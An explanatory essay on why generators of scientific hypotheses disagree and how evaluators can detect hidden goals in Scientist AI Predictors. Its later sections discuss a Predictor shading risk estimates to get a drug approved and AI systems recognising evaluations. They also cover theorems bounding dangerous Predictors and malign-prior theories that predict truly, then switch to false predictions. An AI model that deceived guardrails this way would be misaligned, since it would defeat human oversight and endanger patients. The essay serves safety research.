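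Generators with the same target can still disagree because training takes a finite time. Bengio and colleagues use the term *computational uncertainty* for uncertainty that comes from limited computation. For example, the prior and the data already determine whether the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 5 per cent" about a drug is true. But a Predictor that can't complete the calculation might give the statement a probability of 0.7, and one with a larger computing budget might give it 0.95. More computation would settle the statement, but further experiments on the drug would not.

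Such errors require a safety margin, but it is hard to know how large to make it, because training can go wrong in two different ways.

A generator may find a peak but fit it poorly. Suppose it outputs C only half as often as it should, with probabilities of 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10 for A, B and C. Its estimate of the risk of serious harm is then about 10 per cent instead of 19. The ratio of score to probability is about 9 for A and B but 20 for C. Because one sample in ten is C, this mismatch shows up in the generator's own output, and continued training on that output can correct it.

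G3's error is harder to correct because G3 almost never outputs C and so has little chance to learn C's score. A network may predict from patterns in the theories it has seen that an unvisited region contains good ones, but only trying every theory guarantees that it has found every peak. Giving the generator theories from the scientific literature at least ensures that it doesn't miss those people have already proposed.

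Bengio and colleagues define *epistemic caution* as avoiding confident errors of this kind. A Predictor fails at the 10 per cent level if it gives a statement a probability below 5 per cent when the posterior gives it more than 10 per cent, or above 95 per cent when the posterior gives it less than 90. G3 fails on "the theory is C", while the generator that outputs C half as often as it should does not. Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask. A run that is stuck away from a peak may violate this assumption. The proof also limits only the share of questions on which the Predictor fails, so the Predictor could still fail on a particular question about a rare and serious harm.

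### When each run settles on different peaks

Missed peaks turn variation that belongs inside each generator into variation between them. Suppose one training run finds A and B and another finds A and C, and each gives the theories it has found the right relative probabilities:

| | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| First run | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.95 |
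| Second run | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

The average entropy within the runs is 0.91 bits, well below the posterior's 1.49. Differences between the runs add another 0.33 bits. The runs disagree because they explored different parts of the space of theories, not because either has a preference for or against any theory.

*Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020) studies the same problem in Markov chains that get trapped in separate peaks. In one example, two thirds of the data come from a bell curve centred on 5 and one third from a bell curve centred on −5. The model fixes these proportions, but which centre belongs to the larger group has to be inferred from the data. The posterior has a peak for each assignment. With 30 simulated data points, four of eight chains ended up in the wrong peak.

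In most of the simulations, the two halves of a chain agreed well, with an R̂ below 1.05, so only comparing different chains revealed the problem.

Pooling the eight chains equally would give the wrong assignment a probability of one half, which is far too high. If 20 of the 30 points belong to the larger group, exchanging the groups replaces ten factors of 2/3 in the likelihood with ten factors of 1/3, so the right peak is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as the wrong one. The figure of one half reflects only how many chains happened to start on each side. Yao and colleagues warn that equal weights are not justified in general, although an equal average can still predict better than any single chain.

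Finding the correct weights is hard even after the chains have found every peak. A peak's weight is its total posterior probability, which depends on its width as well as its height. A chain that never leaves a peak doesn't measure this total. Yao and his co-authors instead recommend *stacking*, which chooses the weights so that the weighted combination of peaks best predicts each data point from the others, though they stress that these weights are not posterior probabilities. In another example, half the data come from a distribution centred on 10 and half from one centred on −10, but the model allows only one centre. With 100 data points, the posterior put almost all its probability on the positive peak. Stacking gave that peak a weight of 0.52, which described the data much better.

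Stacking is sensible when the model is wrong and the aim is prediction. But a team that stacks its runs could report a probability of 0.52 for a hypothesis, while a team that samples the posterior correctly reports nearly 1 for the same hypothesis. A comparison between the teams has to use the same method of combining runs for both.

Runs on real text can fall into many groups. Yao and his co-authors fitted a topic model to *Pride and Prejudice*, using 30 chains with random starting points. A topic model sorts passages by the words they tend to share. With five topics, no chain received more than a fifth of the stacking weight. The chains also disagreed about the topic of the novel's first paragraph, whose leading words included "wickham" and "lydia" in one chain and "lady" and "catherine" in another. Someone who had run only two chains might have looked for a meaning in that difference.

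GFlowNets have an advantage over Markov chains here, because trajectory-balance training estimates the total score of the theories that a run covers. If two runs cover separate peaks with totals of 6 and 4, the peaks should have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. When runs overlap, weighting them by their totals double-counts the theories they share. The runs in the table above have totals of 8 and 7 and both include A, so this weighting gives A a probability of 0.67. Dividing A's score between the two runs recovers the posterior. This correction can't restore a theory that every run has missed, and Yao and his co-authors consider it essentially impossible to find every peak when the number of combinations becomes extremely large.

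### Overconfident neural estimators

G3 is overconfident because it excludes a theory that the evidence allows. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) measured how common this fault is in a related technology, simulation-based inference. It estimates the unknown settings of a scientific simulator, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, from the data the simulator should reproduce. The simulator can generate data but gives no formula for the likelihood. Several methods train a neural network to approximate the posterior.

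They tested *expected coverage* by simulating data from known settings and having each method compute the smallest region that should contain those settings with, say, 95 per cent probability. A method is overconfident if its regions contain the true settings in fewer than 95 per cent of the simulations. G3 would fail because it assigns all its probability to A and B, yet the truth lies elsewhere 20 per cent of the time.

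The study covered seven problems, from a toy example to particle physics, epidemics and gravitational waves. Every method was overconfident on at least one. Overconfidence was often worse with few simulations, but using as many as about 131,000 did not always prevent it.

Methods that work in rounds, using an early estimate of the posterior to decide where to run the next simulations, were particularly prone to overconfidence. Hermans and colleagues suggest that if the early estimate wrongly excludes a region, later rounds will simulate little there and reinforce the exclusion. A GFlowNet that trains only on its own output runs the same risk, which may help explain why exploration mattered so much in Deleu's tests.

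They then averaged the posteriors in deep ensembles of five networks. These ensembles consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, although some remained overconfident. Theories A, B and C show how both results can arise. Suppose that some of five runs match G1 and the rest match G3:

| Runs that found C | Average probability of C | Smallest set with at least 95 per cent | How often the set contains the truth |
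|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | A, B | 80 per cent |
| 1 of 5 | 0.04 | A, B | 80 per cent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12 | A, B, C | 100 per cent |

Averaging brings C back into the set only if enough runs have found it, and even then C's probability is still too low. Bagging, which trains each network on a different random resample of the data, did not always raise coverage in the experiments. The researchers suspect that resampling left each network with too little distinct data to learn from.

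Disagreement within an ensemble is also evidence that a run failed. If one run puts the drug's risk at 1 per cent and another at 19, the average is 10 per cent, and a guardrail with a 5 per cent limit would block the drug. But an evaluator who keeps only the average loses the evidence of a failed run, so it is worth storing each run's answers separately.

Hermans and colleagues argue that an estimate that is too broad does less harm than one that is too narrow, because excluding a plausible value can send research in the wrong direction. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a later presentation of the same work, calls perfect approximation unfeasible and avoiding overconfidence a more realistic goal. For a guardrail, which error is worse depends on the question, because a broad posterior that gives too much weight to harmless theories can underestimate a risk.

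A measure of distance between two generators can't distinguish these cases. In an illustration from the 2021 paper, a classifier scored 0.7 at telling samples of the true posterior from samples of an approximation that was too narrow, and also 0.7 when the approximation was too broad. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Coverage does distinguish the two, but measuring it can take a lot of computation. For methods that train anew for each dataset, the researchers repeated the whole procedure on 300 datasets. Evaluating one such method on the common problems took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for methods that train once and then accept any dataset.

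### Generators that divide the peaks between them

Researchers have recently tried to keep GFlowNets from missing peaks by training several generators together. In *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026) report that single GFlowNets often fail to reproduce even simple distributions with several peaks over fairly small spaces. They sort the possible objects into groups, called strata, by an easily calculated property, such as the number of steps needed to build them, and train each generator to sample from one stratum. In their experiments, this sped up training and found more peaks with almost no additional computation.

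The components of such a mixture ought to disagree. Suppose that A and B each have four arrows and C has five. The four-arrow component should output A and B with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and the five-arrow component should always output C. A and B have a total score of 8 and C has a score of 2, so the mixture should choose the four-arrow component 80 per cent of the time. This gives A, B and C their correct probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The four-arrow component is identical to G3, which is exactly right as part of this mixture even though it is badly wrong as a complete generator. Comparing the two components would give the largest possible divergence, so evaluators have to compare whole mixtures.

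The same paper describes another kind of mixture, in which the network receives a list of random numbers as an extra input. Every version of the generator then covers the whole space. The random input helps the network distinguish graphs that standard graph networks confuse. According to the paper's analysis, it also makes the trained generator depend less on the random seed. This should directly reduce differences between generators, but an evaluator would still have to check that the runs had converged on the posterior and not merely on each other.

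da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, bring the R̂ statistic into training. Their method keeps a set of finished objects and repeatedly changes them piece by piece, which is cheaper than building every object from the beginning. The objects can become so similar to their predecessors that training learns little from them. The method therefore restarts the process when R̂ rises above a limit, and training converges faster as a result.

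A finished Particle GFlowNet can output either independent objects or a chain of related ones, which takes less computation. This choice can create a false disagreement. If 1,000 related samples carry as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error of a probability near one half is 0.07 instead of 0.016. Two copies of one generator could then differ by 10 percentage points by chance, and a test that assumed independence would report a highly significant gap.

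### Language models that repeat the same hypotheses

The near-term plan for a Scientist AI is to fine-tune an existing language model to generate hypotheses. A pre-trained language model has learned which texts are likely to follow others, which is different from learning the posterior. It may generate a hypothesis often because many people have written about it, even if the data favour another. Bengio and colleagues don't start their 2026 Predictor from a pre-trained language model, though they suggest that experiments that do could help test the framework.

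Models trained on similar texts may favour the same hypothesis and rarely propose others. Suppose two language models each output A, B and C with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Single samples from the two models disagree only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for two perfect generators, and the divergence between the models is zero. Yet the risk of serious harm implied by either model's probabilities is about 2 per cent instead of 19.

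To detect such narrowness, evaluators can test a model on a small problem, described in words, whose posterior they can calculate. If the three equivalent graphs X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z have equal priors, a faithful generator should output each one 33 times in 100 samples, give or take 5. A model that writes X→Y→Z 90 times has failed, even if every other model does the same. Failing is a clear warning, though passing wouldn't prove that the model is faithful on a harder problem.

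Different sampling settings can also make two copies of one model disagree. A *temperature* below one shifts probability from less likely outputs to more likely ones. If a model chooses among whole theories in one step, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers G1's estimated risk of harm from 19 to 10 per cent.

Another common setting keeps only the most probable outputs, up to a chosen total probability. With a total of 80 per cent, G1 keeps A and B and drops C, so its output has the same distribution as G3's. The network has no fault that further training could fix. Models that write theories word by word apply these settings at every word, so the effect on whole theories is harder to predict. A comparison should therefore use a temperature of one with no cut-off, unless the evaluator wants to test other settings that the deployed system will use.

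### Tests that separate the causes

Four tests distinguish most of these explanations: training both generators longer, having each score the other's theories with the log-ratio check, repeating the training with new seeds, and giving both generators the same prior and data.

| Cause of the gap | Train for longer | Score each other's theories | Use new seeds | Match the prior and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
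| Impossible condition | The answers need not converge | No fault appears | The answers can vary from run to run | The gap can remain |
| Self-fulfilling forecast | The gap remains | No fault appears | The gap follows the scaffold's rule | The gap remains until both answer for the same released value |
| Different prior or data | The gap settles at a fixed size | Each ratio is constant with the generator's own scores but not with the other's | The gap is about the same for every pair | The gap disappears |
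| Missed peak | The gap often remains, then closes quickly if training finds the peak | One generator gives almost no probability to some of the other's high-scoring theories | The gap appears in some pairs and not in others | The gap remains |
| Poorly fitted peak | The gap shrinks gradually | The ratios vary, even on a generator's own theories | The probabilities vary moderately between runs | The gap remains |
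| Different sampling settings | The gap remains | The network's own probabilities pass, but the sample frequencies don't match them | The gap is about the same for every pair | The gap remains until the settings match |

These are the results to expect when there is only one cause. To save work, an evaluator can start by checking the records: the language for theories, the data after preparation, the network or program that computes the scores, and the sampling settings. A mismatch in any of them gives the generators different targets or distorts their output, and finding it may require no new training. The evaluator can then have the generators score each other's theories, using samples it already has. New training runs come last because they take the most work.

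Causes of disagreement can also cancel each other out. Suppose the second team's language gives C a posterior probability of 0.5, but its generator fits C so poorly that it outputs C only 20 per cent of the time. The generator then appears to agree perfectly with G1. If the team switches to the first language and its generator still underestimates C's odds by a factor of four, C's probability falls to about 6 per cent. Matching the priors creates a gap of 14 percentage points by exposing an error that was there from the start. Evaluators should therefore change one thing at a time and run all the tests even when the first comparison looks good.

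Training for longer is a weak test for a missed peak, because a generator that never tries a theory can't learn its score. A stronger test adds the other generator's samples to the training. If one in every hundred theories that G3 trains on comes from G1, then about one in 500 is C, or about 200 in 100,000 attempts. If G3's probability for C then rises towards 0.2 and stays there after the evaluator removes G1's samples, failure to explore is the most likely explanation for the original gap. If the probability remains low, the network may be unable to represent the right distribution, or something in its training may be keeping C's probability down.

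New seeds help only if the runs fail independently and the peak isn't too hard to find. If each run has a 70 per cent chance of finding a peak, five runs will all miss it about once in 400 attempts. At 10 per cent, all five will miss it 59 per cent of the time, and their results will otherwise agree.

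## What a remaining difference shows about hidden goals

Suppose one generator estimates a drug's risk of serious harm at 19 per cent and another estimates it at 1 per cent. The gap remains after longer training and every other check for innocent causes. At least one of the generators must therefore differ from the posterior. Scoring their theories will often show which one does, but it can't show why.

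More samples on the same question won't explain the remaining difference either, because two networks can produce the same outputs for different reasons. G3 never outputs theory C because its training never found that theory. Another network might have exactly the same probabilities on this question because it acquired the goal of getting the drug approved, and so omits C, the only theory in which the drug is dangerous.

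The more often ordinary faults produce the same gap, the less reason the gap gives to suspect a hidden goal. Suppose that one training run in 1,000 acquires a hidden goal and one in 20 has an ordinary fault that the checks miss. Suppose also that half of the runs of either kind depart this far from the posterior, and that sound runs never do. If scoring shows that a generator departs this far, the probability that it has a hidden goal rises twentyfold, from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent, but an ordinary fault is still 50 times as likely.

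The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and the real rate would depend on the training method. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces hidden goals, which it calls *implicit agency*, to two stages of training. A language model first learns to imitate human writers, some of whom express goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for achieving results. If that account is right, there is more reason to suspect hidden goals in a generator fine-tuned from such a model than in one trained from random weights towards a posterior.

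### Errors that serve one outcome

A goal should affect a system's answers to more than one question. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that intention can be recognised when a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a win takes about 100 such moves, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. This is about 660 bits, which Bengio proposes as a measure of how much agency winning requires.

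Evidence of a hidden goal in a generator would be a set of errors that all make one outcome more likely. The set can include both overestimates and underestimates. For example, a network that favoured one manufacturer might understate the harms of its drugs and overstate the harms of rivals' drugs. An evaluator should therefore name an outcome, such as "this company's drugs win approval", and record whether each error helps or hinders it. If 20 errors were independent and equally likely to help or hinder, the chance that all of them would help is about one in a million.

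But errors are rarely independent. If all 20 of the company's drugs act through the mechanism in theory C, a generator that missed C will understate the risk of every one. Testing other companies' drugs that use the same mechanism helps to distinguish a missed theory from a hidden goal. If the generator understates their risk too, that suggests it missed C, whereas errors limited to the company's drugs are harder to explain without a hidden goal. The generator may still have learned those errors from data in which the company's advertising is presented as fact.

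The evaluator must also choose the outcome before seeing the errors. Each error can either help or hinder an outcome, so twenty errors can form about a million patterns. An evaluator who considers a million outcomes should therefore expect to find about one that all twenty errors help, just by chance. An evaluator who thinks of an outcome only after seeing the errors can test it on new questions.

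### Whether a predictor can lack goals

Critics of Scientist AI doubt that the line between predictors and agents is as sharp as the proposal suggests. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone always plays its top-rated move. A very capable predictor would probably also form hypotheses about itself, and systematic errors in its model of the world could have the same effects as a persistent goal.

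The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues accepts part of this. It notes that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who use its answers, so one could regard it as an agent. Such a system would be dangerous if it tried to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions, because it could do so by making the world more predictable.

One reply to the critics is that an agent's outputs depend on their expected effects, whereas an honest predictor's depend only on what is true. This suggests a test. Suppose a guardrail blocks any drug with a risk above 5 per cent, and a Predictor puts a drug's risk at 4 per cent. The evaluator then repeats the question but states that the limit is now 2 per cent. The drug's effect on a patient who takes it hasn't changed, so an honest answer is still 4 per cent. A Predictor that had a hidden goal of getting the drug approved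 would have a reason to answer 1 per cent. The test requires a question whose true answer doesn't depend on the limit. Asking how many people will take the drug wouldn't work, because a stricter limit could change that number.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a network with a hidden goal could still pass if the goal has nothing to do with this drug or if the network recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that existing AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

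### Theorem 5.26

In 2026, LawZero argued that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The argument starts from a harmful event H that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the chance of H, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of H by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. This increase is calculated from the posterior, because a dangerous Predictor's own estimates may be wrong.

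The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If H has a probability of 1 per cent when the system never answers, a threshold of ln 2 (about 0.69) allows the odds to double, which would raise the probability to about 2 per cent.

The argument has three steps. First, a harm that is hard to bring about requires a particular combination of many wrong safety judgements. Second, predictors that make this combination of errors are rare, even among those with the same overall loss. Third, training should not favour these predictors if it does not depend on the consequences of predictions.

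Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rarely a Predictor would make all the errors needed for serious harm, using the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages for each user, or 10,000 errors in all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

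They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the assumption matters a great deal, because a Predictor that never learned that flattery can make people dependent might misjudge thousands of messages for that one reason. If one Predictor in 100 had this gap, and the gap was enough to cause the harm, the dangerous fraction would be at least 1 per cent. Such a Predictor would count as dangerous even if it had no goal, because the definition refers only to effects.

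Theorem 5.26 turns the argument into a bound. It sorts Predictors into narrow *loss bands*, each containing those whose training loss J is about the same. At every training step,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random. Training can multiply the fraction in any band by at most C_bad. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee.

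After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times its original value, and no original value exceeds R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell.

The theorem itself needs only a finite C_bad that holds for every band and every training step, and a training process that never reaches a kind of Predictor that was impossible at the start. A reassuring result needs several further premises:

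- **R_shell is small.** Bengio and colleagues give a geometric argument for this but have not established it for any specific threat. They acknowledge that it can fail if dangerous errors barely affect the loss. G3 has an error of this kind, since leaving out C can add as little as 0.00015 to the average loss. Their design therefore requires training to give questions about harm a minimum share of the weight.
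- **C_bad is small.** The reason to expect this is that training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. A team that kept whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release would break this rule, because influencing events is one way to make forecasts accurate.
- **The prior and the data are neutral.** Someone who engineered either of them could make the posterior itself steer towards harm.
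- **The posterior is safe behind the guardrail.** Many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together exceed the threshold, even if every probability is correct.

### Searching training runs for dangerous Predictors

Researchers cannot compute either factor directly in practice, but Remark 5.29 of the 2026 paper proposes a way to test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from independent random starting points and record their losses. They would then search for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands, especially those where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

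Part of the reason is the number of runs needed. If 300 independent runs contain no dangerous Predictor, the rate among trained Predictors is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million such runs and a search that never overlooked a dangerous Predictor. These runs also provide little evidence about R_shell, which concerns networks before training. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them directly reveals almost nothing about the low-loss bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level.

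They also suggest testing C_bad by comparing networks with similar losses. Researchers could check whether quantities that affect training, such as the gradients, predict which of these networks are dangerous by some proxy measure. If so, training could concentrate on dangerous networks by accident.

Comparing generators can help direct such a search. Two runs with nearly equal losses but very different probabilities for "the drug is harmful" are good candidates for closer study, because the losses alone would not reveal the difference. An evaluator still has to find out whether the departure would cause harm behind the guardrail.

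### Biases that comparisons miss

A generator can have a harmful bias and still pass every comparison, because the bias may be too small to detect. Suppose a guardrail's limit is 5 per cent, the correct risk is 5.2 per cent and a biased generator estimates it at 4.8 per cent. The bias reverses the decision, but detecting it takes about 47,000 samples from each generator. Small biases can also add up. If a bias raises the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points in each of 10,000 decisions, it causes ten additional harms on average.

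A larger bias can go unnoticed if it affects few questions. If a network gives biased answers to one question in 10,000, a comparison on 1,000 randomly chosen questions has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the affected questions. Choosing questions about serious harms improves the odds, but only if the evaluator thinks of the right harm. The bias may also affect how hypotheses are combined. In the earlier example of two drug mechanisms, the generators agreed on how often each mechanism was real but not on how often both were.

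Evaluators can measure some of these limits by building a deliberately biased generator. For example, they could divide the score of every theory in which the drug is harmful by four before training. A perfectly trained generator would then output C about 6 per cent of the time instead of 20, and estimate the risk of serious harm at about 6 per cent instead of 19. Repeating this with smaller changes would show how small a bias the comparison can detect. The result would apply to biases of this type, but a goal that a network acquired by accident might produce a very different pattern.

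Comparing generators with one another also won't reveal a bias they all share, such as a goal inherited from the same language model. Checking each generator against the posterior can reveal it, but only if the scores are correct and the posterior is trustworthy.

### Hidden agendas inside the posterior

The posterior itself might favour theories with a hidden agenda. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by a sceptic, traces this idea to a 2016 blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The universal prior is a mathematical ideal that treats every computer program as a possible theory and penalises length in the same way as the Scientist AI's prior. Christiano argued that some short programs might simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make decisions. They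 could then make their universe output correct predictions of that person's data, to keep their program's posterior probability high. When an important decision came up, they could switch to false predictions.

To see what this would do to the drug example, add a theory M that fits the existing data as well as A does but falsely predicts that the drug is harmless. Its influence depends on its length:

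| Length of M compared with A | M's share of the posterior | Estimated risk of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.05 per cent | 18.8 per cent |
| The same | 33 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| 3 bits shorter | 80 per cent | 3.8 per cent |

In the last case, a guardrail with a 5 per cent limit would approve the drug. Faithful generators would each output M 80 per cent of the time. They would agree with each other and pass the log-ratio check, because M would have the highest score.

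In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied that such theories face two penalties. First, an agenda takes extra bits to describe. Just ten extra bits cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, as in the table's first row, and an elaborate agenda would take many more. Second, working out a plan for taking over would use some of a network's limited computing power, leaving less for accurate predictions. They add that the threat needs more research.

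The first penalty assumes that M consists of an honest theory plus some malicious instructions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* disputes this, describing a program that contains only the laws and starting state of a simple universe. The beings and their plans arise when the program runs, so their agenda adds nothing to its length. Xu's analogy is an invented version of Python that requires every character to appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call a command that runs it. An indirect method can thus be the shortest, and it can bypass any safeguards built into the outer language.

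Xu makes a rough estimate for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. It might take 6 bytes to specify the rules, 8 to specify a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 to specify how to read the output, for a total of 16 bytes. Allowing for uncertainty, he puts a suitable universe at 10 to 1,000 bytes. Nobody has found such a starting pattern, so the 8-byte figure is a guess.

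Even 16 bytes is 128 bits, far more than the ten in the reply. But an honest theory also has to describe a universe and specify which of its events are the data, so the comparison depends on the difference between the two totals. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a calculation by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws. The honest theory needs a starting state and a pointer to our planet, while the malicious one needs a different starting state and a pointer to a simulation of our planet. If the beings ran a trillion simulations and each had as much weight as the real planet, the simulations' combined advantage would be about 40 bits.

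People disagree about which theory would be shorter. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic objects that the beings could not know which part of their universe the program outputs, so their attempts to control the output would be guesses. Christiano replies that an honest theory also needs an awkward rule, to pick out one camera on Earth, and that the beings could try many ways of sending their message at once. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* adds that the universe must be simple and produce life fairly quickly, and that its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. Its author, a former sceptic who now takes the argument more seriously, still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

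The penalty for computation is a better defence for a real Scientist AI. The universal prior does not penalise a theory for its running time, even if the theory simulates a universe for billions of years. A trained network could not carry out that simulation, so it would probably underestimate how well M fits the data. This protection depends on the network's limits, so it could weaken if the network found a way to approximate the beings' output with little computation. The 2026 design does not exclude such theories by definition, since it allows causal models written as computer code of any length.

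Bengio and colleagues also replied in 2026 that a posterior can include theories about malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, just as a detective can consider that a suspect is lying. If such a theory became dominant, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. The theory would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent intended, so the guardrail would become more cautious.

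This works well for an agent who acts inside the world that the theory describes. If a theory includes someone poisoning a batch of the drug, it predicts harm and the guardrail blocks the batch. In Christiano's scenario, the agents control the prediction itself, and M predicts that a harmful drug will cause no harm, which would make the guardrail less cautious. Asking for explanations could still expose M if the explanation mentioned the simulated universe.

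As another check, evaluators could train generators that write theories in different languages. Xu expects the beings to concentrate on versions of the prior in which their own universe is especially short to describe. In a different language M might be much longer, and the generators would then disagree. Theories without hidden goals also gain or lose weight when the language changes, so a disagreement would not be enough to show a hidden goal. Evaluators could still use it to decide which theories to read first, especially any that match the others on all past data and differ only on a decision that matters.
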